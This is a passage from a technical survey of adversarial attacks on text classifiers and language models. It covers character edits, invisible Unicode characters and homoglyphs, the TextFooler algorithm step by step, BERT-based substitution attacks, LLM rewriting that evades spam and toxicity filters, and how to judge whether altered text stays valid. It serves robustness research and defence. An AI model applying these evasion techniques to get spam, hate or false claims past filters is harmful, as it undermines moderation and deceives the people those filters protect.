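Charmer succeeded more often with fewer edits, so a looser edit limit cannot explain its higher success rate. It was slower, taking 8.74 seconds per news story on BERT compared with 0.81 for DeepWordBug.

However, some of Charmer's successes may not be valid. It has no rule against producing real words, so one substitution can turn "The film is not funny" into "The film is now funny", which changes the correct label. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) mentions the same problem with image generators, where changing one character can turn a word into another and put a different object in the picture. Abad Rocamora and colleagues measured how similar the original and altered texts were using a sentence encoder, a model that turns a sentence into a vector, but a high similarity score does not guarantee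 that the correct label is the same.

### How an edit reaches the model

BERT and most later language models use a tokenizer, which cuts text into pieces, called tokens, from a fixed list. It usually keeps a common word as one token and splits an unusual string into several. "Network" might be one token, while "netw0rk" might become "net", "w", "0" and "rk". The edit distance is 1, but the model receives four tokens and has to recover the word from pieces that rarely occur together. Adding a space inside a word, or removing one between two words, can have a similar effect.

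Models that take characters as input avoid this problem, but a misspelling can move their internal representation of a word towards those of unrelated words. Ebrahimi and colleagues saw this in their news classifier. When they changed "local" to "loral", the closest words were "moral", "Moral", "morals" and "coral". When they changed "Alps" to "llps", the closest words were "lips", "laps", "legs" and "slips".

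### Typing errors and current language models

Recent studies have mostly tested language models on random typing errors. Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026), in *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, tested 41 models of up to 9 billion parameters on sorting voice assistant requests into 60 types, then added random typos to 500 requests. Among the 28 models with accuracy above 30% on the clean text, typos reduced accuracy by between 1.3 percentage points (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct) and 25.9 points (DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B). Qwen2-7B-Instruct had the highest clean accuracy, at 71.8%, but lost 11.7 points, so clean accuracy is a poor guide to how well a model copes with typos. The study used only one random set of typos, so small differences between models are unreliable.

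The effect of typos also depends on the task. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) reports that Qwen models' performance hardly changed at a 10% typo rate when they had to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On multi-step arithmetic problems, their accuracy fell from about 40% to about 27% at a 70% typo rate. These two typo rates are far apart, but reasoning suffered more than classification across the model families in the study.

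Random typos show how a model copes with careless typing, but they reveal much less about how it would cope with an attacker who searches for effective edits. Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026), in *Evasion Attacks*, tested a DistilBERT spam filter on a few messages altered by a fixed series of edits, such as "cust0mer" for "customer" and extra spaces. None of the edits made the filter accept a spam message. DistilBERT is a smaller version of BERT, and Charmer fooled BERT on every film review that BERT had classified correctly. The tasks differ, but the lack of a search in the spam test probably explains much of the gap. Similarly, Qwen2.5's loss of 1.3 points does not show how it would fare against Charmer.

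Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) warn in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* that limiting the size of an attack's search can make a model look misleadingly robust. They edited characters and words to attack models that score texts, including ones that rank search results, and allowed up to 512 steps with 256 candidates at each.

### Characters that readers cannot see

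All the edits so far leave a visible mistake. Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021), in *Bad Characters*, used Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, to alter the stored text without visibly altering what appears on the screen. *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (2024), which applies the same idea to program code, describes four ways to do it:

- Invisible characters, such as the zero-width non-joiner, which keeps two letters from joining and has no shape of its own.
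- Homoglyphs, which are different characters with the same shape, such as the Latin and Cyrillic "a".
- Reordering, which uses a control character that makes text run from right to left. An attacker can store a word backwards and have it appear the right way round.
- Deletion, which adds a backspace character after an unwanted letter so that neither appears.

Edit distance measures these changes poorly because it counts stored characters. Replacing a Latin "a" with a Cyrillic one counts as one edit, the same as changing "good" to "food". A reordered word may be many edits from the original even though it looks the same to a reader. The model, however, receives the stored characters. *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022), a study of attacks on fact-checking systems, explains that the tokenizer turns such characters into "unknown" tokens or the wrong word pieces.

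Boucher and colleagues reported that three such changes could break most of the models they tested. TextAttack includes a version of their attack. It searches by differential evolution, which keeps a set of candidates and combines them to make new ones. An earlier study, *Text Processing Like Humans Do* (2019), used characters that merely look similar, and found that they hardly affected human readers but sharply reduced the performance of language systems.

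Invisible changes almost certainly preserve the correct label because people see the same text, whereas a tester using ordinary misspellings has to check that people still understand it. However, the invisibly altered characters may never reach the model. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) tested whether they get through in text messages. Invisible characters and homoglyphs survived both SMS and its successor RCS and displayed identically on Android phones and iPhones, and the study limited its test of undetectable changes to these two kinds. The specification for the comment filter allows only ordinary keyboard characters, which rules out all four kinds of invisible change. That is reasonable if the site rejects other characters, but if it accepts them, the test leaves out some of the attacker's best options.

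### Cleaning the text first

Normalization can counter invisible changes by converting text to a standard form before the model receives it. A program can strip invisible characters, undo reordering and replace homoglyphs with the usual letters. The Unicode Consortium publishes lists of characters that have the same shape or that people often confuse, and Boucher and colleagues offer a tool that detects invisible changes. They conclude that language systems need to sanitize their input as other software does.

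A site that expects only English has little reason not to normalize its input. On other sites, normalization can damage genuine text, since Persian spelling uses the zero-width non-joiner, and Arabic and Hebrew run from right to left. Normalization also doesn't correct ordinary misspellings such as "loral", which contain only normal letters.

Spelling correction can counter character-level edits, but the evidence on how well it works is mixed. Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested two defences that process text before it reaches BERT. One, from Pruthi and colleagues in 2019, guesses the intended word. The other, from Jones and colleagues in 2020, groups words with their likely misspellings and gives the model only the group. The original tests assumed an attacker who follows five rules: they edit each word at most once, leave its first letter alone, leave its last letter alone, skip words of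 fewer than four letters, and use only lowercase English letters. The table shows Charmer's success rate with and without these rules.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Success with all five rules | Success with no rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.43% | 96.65% | 100% |
| Spelling correction | 88.53% | 70.34% | 100% |
| Word groups | 83.94% | 0.96% | 100% |

Under the five rules, word groups have a measured robust accuracy of about 83%, compared with 3% for the undefended model. If the attacker may also use characters other than lowercase letters, with the other four rules unchanged, the attack success rate rises from 0.96% to 98.09% and robust accuracy drops below 2%. Allowing edits to the first letter gives a success rate of 88.93%, and allowing edits to the last gives 71.72%. Dropping the rule about short words changes nothing.

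The rules are based on research showing that people can read words with scrambled inner letters, and they aim to keep each word readable. They may be close enough for testing against accidental typing errors, though people do mistype first letters and leave out spaces. An attacker has no reason to follow them. A spammer or troll can split a word with a space, which a word-by-word corrector handles badly, or make one word unreadable if the message still comes across. Both defences also reduce accuracy on clean text, by 3.9 and 8.5 percentage points.

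The other main defense is to train the model on altered text. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained BERT on text with single edits chosen by Charmer, the success rate of one-edit attacks fell from 64.02% to 20.34%, and clean accuracy fell from 92.43% to 87.20%. TextFooler, which replaces whole words, succeeded about 95% of the time both before and after the training.

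## Running word-substitution and paraphrase attacks

TextFooler and similar attacks replace whole words with other correctly spelled words, so a spelling corrector can't undo them. But a substitution can change the text's meaning, so these attacks need more checks than character edits do.

### TextFooler step by step

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, designed TextFooler for an attacker who can submit texts and see the model's score for each label, but knows nothing else about the model. It works as follows:

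1. Delete each word in turn and record how far the score for the correct label falls. This drop is the word's importance. If the deletion changes the label, add the rise in the new label's score.
2. Sort the words by importance, leaving out stop words such as "the" and "when".
3. Take the most important word and fetch up to 50 neighbours from the counter-fitted word vectors, the ones that keep synonyms close and antonyms apart. A neighbour needs a cosine similarity above 0.7, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way.
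4. Discard neighbours with a different part of speech.
5. Put each remaining neighbour into the text, and discard it if a sentence encoder gives the whole text too low a similarity score.
6. Query the model with the rest. If any of them change the label, choose the one that keeps the text closest to the original, and stop. Otherwise keep the one that lowers the correct label's score most, and return to step 3 with the next word. The attack fails if the words run out.

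In this invented example, a classifier gives the review "A charming film with a clever script" a score of 0.94 for "positive".

| Deleted word | Score for "positive" | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| charming | 0.45 | 0.49 + 0.49 = 0.98 |
| clever | 0.78 | 0.16 |
| script | 0.90 | 0.04 |
| film | 0.92 | 0.02 |

Deleting "charming" changes the classifier's prediction to "negative", so the word's importance includes both the drop in the "positive" score and the equal rise in the "negative" score. TextFooler tries to replace "charming" first, then "clever". The similarity threshold here is 0.80.

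| Original word | Candidate | Part of speech | Similarity of the text | Score for "positive" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| charming | enchantment | Noun, discarded | | |
| charming | seductive | Adjective | 0.74, discarded | |
| charming | delightful | Adjective | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| charming | cute | Adjective | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| clever | smart | Adjective | 0.89 | 0.58 |
| clever | crafty | Adjective | 0.86 | 0.41 |
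| clever | cunning | Adjective | 0.83 | 0.37 |

No substitute for "charming" flips the label, so the attack keeps "cute", which lowers the score most. For the next word, both "crafty" and "cunning" flip the label. TextFooler picks "crafty" because it keeps the text closer to the original, even though "cunning" lowers the score further. The result is "A cute film with a crafty script". The attack uses 13 queries: one for the original, seven for the deletions and five for the candidates.

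The paper describes step 5 of the attack as comparing the new text with the original, but its pseudocode compares the new text with the text as altered so far. Under the pseudocode, a series of small changes could add up to a large one. Anyone who reimplements the attack has to choose between the two versions.

The attack depends heavily on the ranking in step 1. When Jin and colleagues replaced the same share of words but chose them at random, BERT's accuracy on short film reviews was 68.3%, compared with 11.5% under the full attack. Removing the similarity check had a smaller effect, lowering accuracy from 11.5% to 6.2%.

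### Where the substitutes come from

PWWS (Ren et al., 2019) takes its substitutes from WordNet, a database that groups English words into sets of synonyms. For each word, it finds the synonym that lowers the correct label's score most and multiplies that drop by a weight for the word's importance. It then replaces words in order of this product, starting with the highest. TextFooler ranks the words before it looks for substitutes, so it can start with an important word that has no good substitute.

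WordNet and word vectors both supply substitutes for a word without using the rest of the sentence. *BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) gives the example of "The restaurant service was poor", where a synonym list may include "broke" for "poor". Its attack uses a masked language model, which predicts a hidden word from the words around it. The attack hides a word, takes BERT's 50 best predictions, and removes those that have a different part of speech or bring the text's similarity to the original below 0.8. A prediction can fit the sentence and still reverse its meaning, as when BERT predicts "bad" in place of "good" in "the food was good".

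In *BERT-ATTACK*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2020) give BERT the full sentence without masking the word to be replaced. They argue that if "cat" were masked in "I like the cat", "dog" would fit just as well. This also saves time, because one pass through BERT gives suggestions for every position. For sentiment tasks, they use a dictionary to remove antonyms from the suggestions. Rare words still take a lot of computation, because BERT splits them into pieces and the attack has to rank every combination of suggested pieces. With 50 suggestions for each of three pieces, there are 125,000 combinations.

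CLARE, the attack in *Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack* (2020), can also insert a word, turning "I recommend" into "I highly recommend", or merge two neighbouring words into one. It finds the best edit at each position, then chooses an order in which to apply the edits.

| Attack | Source of substitutes | Source uses the sentence | Permitted edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| PWWS | WordNet | No | Replace |
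| TextFooler | Counter-fitted word vectors | No | Replace |
| BERT-Attack | BERT, with the word visible | Yes | Replace |
| BAE | BERT, with the word hidden | Yes | Replace, insert |
| CLARE | A masked language model | Yes | Replace, insert, merge |

The kinds of edits an attack can make may matter more than the source of its replacement words. In Garg and Ramakrishnan's tests on short film reviews, TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy to 30.7%, while BAE reduced it only to 44.1% when limited to replacing words. When BAE could either replace a word or insert one next to it, accuracy fell to 20.3%, so BAE's advantage over TextFooler on these reviews came from the insertions.

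Results also depend on the attack's settings. Garg and Ramakrishnan measured 30.7% for TextFooler, while Jin and colleagues had earlier measured 11.5% on the same dataset and the same kind of model. The altered texts had an average similarity score of 0.90 in Garg and Ramakrishnan's tests, compared with 0.65 in the earlier ones, so a stricter similarity filter probably explains much of the difference.

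### Searching the combinations

Once the attack has its substitutes, it must decide which words to replace together. Lei, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, define $f(A)$ as the highest score that the attacker's chosen label can reach when the attack may replace only the words at positions $A$. With at most $m$ replacements, the task is to find

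$$\max_{|A|\le m} f(A).$$

They prove that this problem is NP-hard in general, which means that nobody knows a method that solves every case quickly.

TextFooler, PWWS, BERT-Attack and BAE all use greedy searches, which settle one word and move on to the next. A greedy search works well if replacements have diminishing returns, so that replacing word $i$ helps less when the attack has already replaced more words:

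$$f(A\cup\{i\})-f(A)\;\ge\;f(B\cup\{i\})-f(B)\quad\text{whenever } A\subseteq B \text{ and } i\notin B.$$

Mathematicians call such a function submodular. If $f$ is submodular, a greedy search, which adds the best position at each step, reaches at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible value. Suppose this guarantee held for the probabilities of a two-label classifier. If the best attack could raise the wrong label to 0.95, the greedy attack would reach at least 0.60 and flip the answer, but if the best attack could reach only 0.70, the greedy attack might stop at 0.44 and fail.

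Lei and colleagues prove submodularity only for two simplified kinds of network, and ordinary texts can easily violate it. If a review praises a film twice, rewording either piece of praise may hardly lower the score because the other remains, while rewording both flips the label. Their attack is designed to catch such cases by using the gradient to pick several influential words and testing replacements for them together.

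Their attack also paraphrases whole sentences. In a long, affectionate review of a dog groomer, it reworded one sentence about prices, changing "big name conglomerates out there" to "big names below", among other changes. The classifier's prediction went from 100% positive to 100% negative.

A genetic search, which Alzantot and colleagues used in 2018, keeps a population of altered texts. In each generation, it selects parents mainly from the texts that come closest to fooling the model, builds each new text by taking every word from one of two parents, and makes another random substitution. Particle swarm search, which Zang and colleagues applied to text in 2020, also improves many texts at once. It updates each text by copying some words from that text's best version so far and others from the best version in the whole swarm. Both methods can undo an early mistake, which a greedy search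 cannot, but they usually need many more queries.

Li and colleagues compared three attacks on BERT. The table gives measured robust accuracy, with the average number of queries per text in brackets.

| Texts (average length) | Clean accuracy | Genetic attack | TextFooler | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News stories (43 words) | 94.2% | 51% (3,495) | 12.5% (357) | 10.6% (213) |
| Film reviews (215 words) | 90.9% | 45.7% (6,493) | 13.6% (1,134) | 11.4% (454) |
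| Real and fake news articles (885 words) | 97.8% | 58.3% (28,508) | 19.3% (4,403) | 15.5% (1,558) |

These figures are not a fair comparison of the search methods, because each attack permits different changes. The genetic attack's figures for film reviews and long articles also come from only 50 texts each.

### Optimizing a distribution over tokens

Guo and colleagues' continuous relaxation adjusts every position at once. For a text of $n$ tokens and a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, the attack stores an $n\times V$ table $\Theta$, and a softmax turns each row into probabilities for the token at one position. With 43 tokens and a vocabulary of 30,000, the table has about 1.3 million entries. The attack starts by setting the entry for each original token to 12 or 15 and all the others to zero. With a value of 12 and this vocabulary, each original token starts with a probability of about 84%.

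To follow the gradient, the attack needs random samples that vary smoothly with $\Theta$. It gets them from the Gumbel-softmax formula,

$$\tilde\pi_{i,j}=\frac{\exp\big((\Theta_{i,j}+g_{i,j})/T\big)}{\sum_{v=1}^{V}\exp\big((\Theta_{i,v}+g_{i,v})/T\big)},$$

where $g$ is random noise and $T$ is a temperature. At a high temperature, each position holds a smooth blend of tokens. As $T$ approaches zero, nearly all the probability goes to a single token, so the sample comes close to being an actual text.

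The attack then minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}(\Theta)=\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\tilde\pi)\big]+\lambda_{\text{lm}}\,\mathrm{NLL}(\tilde\pi)+\lambda_{\text{sim}}\,\rho(x,\tilde\pi).$$

The loss $\ell$ reaches zero once the model scores a wrong label above the correct one by a set margin. $\mathrm{NLL}$ is high when a language model assigns the text a low probability, and $\rho$ is high when the text's meaning seems to differ from that of the original $x$. After 100 steps of gradient descent, the attack samples up to 100 texts. This takes about 20 seconds per adversarial example, roughly as long as BERT-Attack.

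The two $\lambda$ weights set penalties rather than limits, so a damaging enough swap can outweigh them. In a news story about the European Union's accession talks with Turkey, the attack replaced "Turkey" with "Barcelona". The set of texts the attack may produce is undefined, so a tester cannot say which perturbation set the robust accuracy refers to. Filtering the sampled texts afterwards would fix this, but Guo and colleagues only mention the option and did not use it. Their method also cannot insert or delete tokens.

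An attacker can reuse the finished distribution against another model. Guo and colleagues optimized it on GPT-2, an early language model, then submitted samples to BERT until BERT misclassified one, using only the labels BERT returned. On news stories, this reduced BERT's accuracy to 8.8% with 107 queries per text, about half as many as BERT-Attack needed, though BERT-Attack needs no gradient from any model.

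### TextFooler's results on the models of 2019

Jin and colleagues used TextFooler to attack BERT, one of the strongest language models at the time. Across five classification tasks, the attack cut BERT's accuracy from 86.0–97.8% to 6.6–19.3%. Older networks did worse. An LSTM's accuracy on long film reviews fell from 89.8% to 0.3% after TextFooler changed only 5.1% of the words.

A single accuracy figure can hide large differences between labels. TextFooler easily made models classify real news articles as fake, but rarely made them classify fake articles as real. Someone testing a fake-news detector would care most about the second error, because it lets false stories through.

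Texts that fooled one model often failed to fool another. The LSTM still correctly classified 85.1% of the film reviews that TextFooler had altered to fool BERT. A new model can therefore look robust when tested on a saved collection of adversarial texts, even if an attack aimed at that model would fool it.

### Language models that write the altered text

Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *From Insight to Exploit*, used language models to rewrite messages that GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B had correctly flagged as spam, hateful, toxic or false. In their stronger attack, one model explains why the target model flagged the message, turns the explanation into rewriting instructions, follows them, and scores the result's similarity to the original from 1 to 10. If the target still flags the message or the similarity is too low, the attack tries again, for up to eight rounds. Unlike TextFooler,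 which also needs the target's confidence scores, this attack needs only its labels.

They compared it with PromptAttack, a 2023 method in which a language model follows fixed instructions, such as adding typos, swapping in synonyms or paraphrasing. The table gives attack success rates.

| Messages | GPT-4o, adaptive attack | GPT-4o, PromptAttack | Llama-3-70B, adaptive attack | Llama-3-70B, PromptAttack |
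|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam text messages | 51.5% | 1.0% | 63.5% | 0% |
| Other spam | 47.4% | 0% | 61.3% | 0% |
| Hateful or offensive tweets | 96.8% | 0% | 98.9% | 1.1% |
| Toxic comments | 75.0% | 0% | 86.0% | 0% |
| False political claims | 65.5% | 1.2% | 100% | 0% |

The successful rewrites of hateful tweets are hard to count as failures of the target, because the rewriting may have removed the hate. In one example, the instructions asked for a version without any hateful or offensive language, and a tweet that had used a slur for a woman became a remark about "this person". A filter is probably right to pass the new tweet. Sultana and colleagues acknowledge that the rewritten messages often seemed less aggressive. A separate hate-speech classifier accepted all of the successful rewrites, as one would expect if the hate was gone. Similarly, a false claim that a congressman was responsible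 for a loan guarantee became a different claim, that he supported it.

The spam results are more convincing, because a rewritten message only has to work as spam. One rewrite turned a suspicious "customer service announcement" into a polite note about billing and kept the phone number. But others replaced links and phone numbers with placeholders. A spammer would have to put the real ones back, and the filter might then catch the message.

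### JevAdvBench and its noise floor

*JevAdvBench* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests Jev, a typed decision model, which answers a question with a probability, an option from a list or a level on a scale, and writes no text. The benchmark has 862 questions and twelve attacks. Three of the attacks reword the input: one edits characters, one substitutes synonyms and one paraphrases a passage. In the synonym attack, a language model proposes substitutes and a greedy search replaces the most important words, using up to 256 queries.

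Jev can give different answers to identical requests, so some apparent successes may be due to chance. To measure this, Hu and colleagues repeated unchanged questions that Jev had already answered correctly twice. It got 4 of 2,388 repeats wrong, an error rate of 0.17%, which they call the noise floor. Even at this low rate, a random error becomes likelier as a search makes more queries. If every query had an independent 0.17% risk of a random error, submitting each question unchanged 256 times would produce at least one wrong answer on about 35% of questions.

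For this reason, a wrong answer during the search does not count as a success. When the search is over, they send the original and the altered version three more times each. The original must be right at least twice, and the altered version must be wrong at least twice. If random errors are independent and occur at a rate $\varepsilon$, the chance of two or more in three is

$$3\varepsilon^2(1-\varepsilon)+\varepsilon^3,$$

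or about 1 in 119,000 when $\varepsilon$ is 0.17%. The real chance is probably higher, because errors tend to cluster on borderline questions. It still stays below 0.17% on average as long as no question goes wrong more than half the time, so comparing success rates with the noise floor is cautious. However, the noise floor comes from unchanged questions, and Jev's answers may vary more on an altered text that has left it nearly undecided.

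Synonym substitution flipped 9.1% of Jev's correct decisions and paraphrasing flipped 8.0%. Both rates are well above the noise floor but far below TextFooler's results on BERT. Character edits flipped 24.1%, although successful searches needed a median of 578 queries. Search also mattered for rewording attacks. In a sample of them, the language model's first proposal flipped only 0.8% of decisions, much like PromptAttack's results on GPT-4o.

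Better models explain only part of the drop since 2019. Hu and colleagues discarded altered texts whose correct answer had changed, and without that step synonyms would have flipped 27.5%. TextFooler's published results had no such filter, and stricter constraints alone had cut its success rate on older models to below 20%. The 9.1% is approximate because language models reviewed the texts, and their verdicts matched another model's case-by-case labels only about three-quarters of the time. Also, only texts that had fooled some model went through the strictest check, which pushes the success rate down.

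Adding text did far more damage than rewording it. An invalid argument for a wrong answer flipped 77.2% of decisions, and a direct command to give that answer flipped 92.0%. In one question, a customer asks how many disposable virtual cards they can make per day, and the correct option is "limit". When the attack replaced "How" with "In what manner", the question stopped making sense, but Jev still chose "limit" with full confidence. When the attack instead added an argument that the number of cards depends on the account balance, Jev chose "balance" with at least 0.96 confidence.

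## Checking that altered text keeps its meaning

An altered text that fools a model is a fair test only if it is valid, meaning that it has the same correct answer as the original and could occur in the real setting. Attacks on text often produce invalid outputs. Testers can run automatic filters during the attack, ask people to label a sample of the texts that get through, and then use those labels to correct the attack success rate.

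### How automatic filters fail

Word-substitution attacks start from lists of supposed synonyms. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, checked how many of the substitutes are really synonyms, using 26,600 word swaps from 4,140 news stories that PWWS had altered to fool a BERT classifier. PWWS gets its substitutes from WordNet, which lists synonyms separately for each sense of a word, but the attack does not distinguish between senses. In "I highly recommend it", the verb means to express a good opinion, and WordNet's only synonym for that sense is "commend". PWWS can also choose "urge" or "advocate", which belong to another sense, as when a travel agent recommends staying at home.

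Only 20.2% of the swaps matched the sense the original word had in its sentence. Another 75.4% matched a different sense of the word, and about 3.8% were other forms of the same word. A program assigned the senses, so some are probably wrong, but too few to change the finding that most swaps matched a different sense.

The other sources of substitutes did worse by this measure. For each word that TextFooler had replaced, Chiang and Lee collected 30 candidates from word vectors and 30 from BERT. The 30 candidates from word vectors included an average of 0.22 synonyms in the right sense. For BERT, the average was 0.14 when the original word was left in the input and 0.08 when it was masked.

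An attack's constraints are supposed to remove unsuitable substitutes. Chiang and Lee measured how well a threshold on word-vector similarity separates synonyms that match the original word's sense in context from other substitutes. Their scale runs from 0.5, which is no better than chance, to 1, which is perfect separation.

| Right-sense synonyms against | Score |
|---|---|
| Antonyms | 0.980 |
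| Random rare words | 0.919 |
| Random common words | 0.900 |
| Synonyms in the wrong sense | 0.627 |
| Other forms of the same word | 0.433 |

The threshold removes opposites and unrelated words, but it barely distinguishes the right sense from the wrong one. The last row is below chance because "recommends" is closer to "recommend" than "commend" is. Raising the threshold therefore favours changes of word form, which often break the grammar.

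Sentence encoders, which compare whole texts, also let bad swaps through. Chiang and Lee replaced up to ten words in news stories that averaged about 39 words. Even when they replaced ten words with random common ones, the average similarity stayed at roughly 0.80 or higher. Attacks often set the minimum similarity at about 0.85 or lower. Swapping in antonyms lowered the score about as much as swapping in synonyms.

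Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov (2022), in *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks*, argue that these encoders can rate opposites as similar because much of their training consists of predicting words or sentences from their surroundings, and "good" and "bad" appear in the same surroundings. They built an encoder from seven classifiers trained on labelled texts, which should place "This movie is so good" and "This movie is so bad" far apart. They report that attacks using this encoder produced 1.2 to 5.1 times as many successful examples that kept their meaning as attacks using existing encoders. However, one of the seven classifiers was trained on Yelp reviews, and the attacks were also tested on Yelp reviews. If an edit misleads both the target model and the classifiers in the filter, the similarity score may fall and the filter may reject a valid text.

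Grammar checkers also miss many errors. Chiang and Lee took 1,039 news texts in which LanguageTool, an open-source checker, had found no errors, and changed an average of 4.37 verbs per text to the wrong form. LanguageTool then reported an average of 0.97 errors per text.

A constraint can also fail because of how the attack applies it. TextFooler, when implemented according to its pseudocode, compares each new text with the previous version instead of the original. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) measured the effect of this in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*. On news stories, the sentence check lowered TextFooler's success rate against BERT only from 88.79% to 84.99%. When they compared every version with the original text at the same threshold, the rate fell to 24.95%. For Yelp reviews of businesses, the same change lowered it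 from 90.47% to 49.22%.

### Tightening the filters

Testers can set the thresholds using human ratings. Morris and colleagues showed crowd workers the original and altered texts side by side, with the differences highlighted, and asked them to rate their agreement that the changes "preserve the original meaning" from 1 ("Strongly Disagree") to 5 ("Strongly Agree"). The researchers wanted an average of at least 4. TextFooler's outputs averaged 3.28, and those of the earlier genetic attack averaged 2.70.

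The wording of the question affects how people judge meaning. The crowdsourcing platform has a ready-made form for rating how similar two texts are, but Morris and colleagues warn that people tend to call texts similar when they share most of their words, even if the meaning has changed. Even with a better question, people often disagreed. Ten people judged each pair of texts, and on average only about five chose the most common answer.

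Morris and colleagues used surveys like this to set the thresholds of TFAdjusted, their stricter version of TextFooler. They first asked people about pairs of words and set the minimum word similarity at 0.9. Keeping that threshold, they generated texts at five levels of sentence similarity from 0.95 to 0.99 and asked ten people about each of 100 texts per level. They chose 0.98, where the judges agreed on average that the meaning was the same. They also added a grammar checker, LanguageTool. The table shows the results on BERT.

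| Texts | Success, TextFooler | Success, TFAdjusted | Rating, TextFooler | Rating, TFAdjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41 | 4.06 |
| Yelp reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| Short film reviews | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37 | 4.18 |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 94.5% | 7.2% | | |
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 95.1% | 14.8% | | |

Most of the drop comes from the word threshold. Without it, TFAdjusted's success rate rises to between 52.9% and 87.1%, depending on the dataset. Removing the sentence threshold raises it to between 22.9% and 45.0%, and removing the grammar checker adds less than two percentage points.

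The last success rates are not the share of texts on which a valid attack exists, because a threshold set where the average judge agrees also excludes good substitutes that score lower. Hauser and colleagues make this objection, and people in their survey accepted some swaps well below TFAdjusted's thresholds. The filters also let bad texts through. Chiang and Lee found that TFAdjusted often just changes the form of a verb, because such changes pass the strict similarity thresholds and LanguageTool misses the resulting errors. Stricter filters improve the average quality of the texts, but a tester still needs people to judge how many are valid.

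### Asking people for the label

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, surveyed 378 people about more than 3,000 original and altered film or business reviews of up to 50 words. The altered reviews came from nine word-based attacks on sentiment classifiers. In the first part of the survey, each participant saw five altered and five original reviews one at a time, never two versions of the same review. They said whether each review was positive or negative, and whether a person had written it or a computer had altered it.

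Participants gave the original label to 71.86% of the altered reviews. They disagreed with it on the other 28.14%, but also on 11.22% of the untouched reviews. Some disagreement would occur even if every altered review kept its meaning, because some reviews are mixed, some dataset labels are wrong, and some participants answer carelessly. The disagreement rate on untouched reviews therefore has to be the baseline, and alteration added about 17 percentage points to it.

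Estimating the share of valid texts takes one more assumption. Let $q$ be the share of altered texts that people label correctly, $b$ the same share for originals, and $w$ the chance that people still choose the original label for a text that has become invalid. If a share $v$ of the altered texts is valid, and people label valid texts as accurately as originals, then

$$q = v\,b+(1-v)\,w, \qquad\text{so}\qquad v=\frac{q-w}{b-w}.$$

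If every invalid review has switched from positive to negative or the reverse, and people choose its original label only by mistake, then $w$ is 11.22% and 78% of the altered reviews are valid. If the invalid reviews are instead so muddled that people guess, $w$ is 50% and only 56% are valid. The survey offered only two labels, so its results don't show which assumption is closer to the truth. A third option, such as "can't tell", would have helped.

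Suspicion rates also need to be compared with the rate for original text. Participants thought that a computer had altered 60.33% of the altered reviews, but also 21.43% of the originals. Morris and colleagues similarly found that workers suspected 57.0% of TextFooler's outputs and 18.6% of originals. Suspicion measures naturalness, which is separate from validity and matters only in some settings. Even a single attack can do well on one and poorly on the other.

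| Attack | Reviews given the original label | Reviews suspected of alteration |
|---|---|---|
| IGA (genetic) | 87.5% | 59.1% |
| Kuleshov (greedy) | 86.8% | 63.9% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% |
| FGA (faster genetic) | 84.2% | 46.5% |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% |
| PSO (particle swarm) | 63.5% | 68.5% |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% |
| None (originals) | 88.78% | 21.43% |

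The outputs of BAE and CLARE are among the three least suspicious, but people did little better than chance at recovering the original label from them. Both attacks choose words that a language model predicts, and these can fit a sentence while reversing the opinion it expresses. For the top four attacks, people's label results did not differ significantly from their results on the original texts.

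Dyrmishi and colleagues deliberately sampled small and large edits about equally, but real attacks may produce more of one than the other, so these averages do not describe an attack's typical output. This may not matter much for the labels, since they found no link between the number of changed words and validity, but suspicion rose with the number of changes.

The PWWS row suggests that matching dictionary senses is too strict a test of whether a text keeps its label. For example, "I highly urge it" is clumsy English, but most readers would still take it as praise. Chiang and Lee's altered news stories had more than six swaps each, and only a fifth of those swaps matched the right sense. If one wrong sense were enough to change the label, almost none of PWWS's texts would be valid. Yet Dyrmishi and colleagues' participants gave the original label to about three-quarters of the reviews PWWS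 had altered. That gap is too large to be explained entirely by one study using news and the other using reviews.

Chiang and Lee argue that a substitute should at least be a WordNet synonym of the word it replaces. They admit that even a synonym in the right sense may not fit the surrounding words, but say that a word that isn't a synonym is even less likely to be valid. This rule is reasonable for an attack that claims to substitute synonyms, but it is much less useful for judging whether the classifier was wrong to change its answer.

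### The dispute over whether BERT is robust

Hauser and colleagues argue that attacks on BERT succeed mainly because they feed it poor text. They asked crowd workers to rate individual word swaps from four attacks on a scale from 1 to 7, showing each swap within a window of 11 words. A swap counted as preserving meaning if its average rating was above 5, the score for "Somewhat Agree". By this standard, 24% of TextFooler's swaps preserved meaning, compared with 13% for PWWS, 7% for BERT-Attack and 3% for BAE.

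An attack usually changes several words, and Hauser and colleagues required all of them to be acceptable. They estimated the share of valid attacks as

$$\sum_{i} p(i)\,p_{\text{val}}^{\,i},$$

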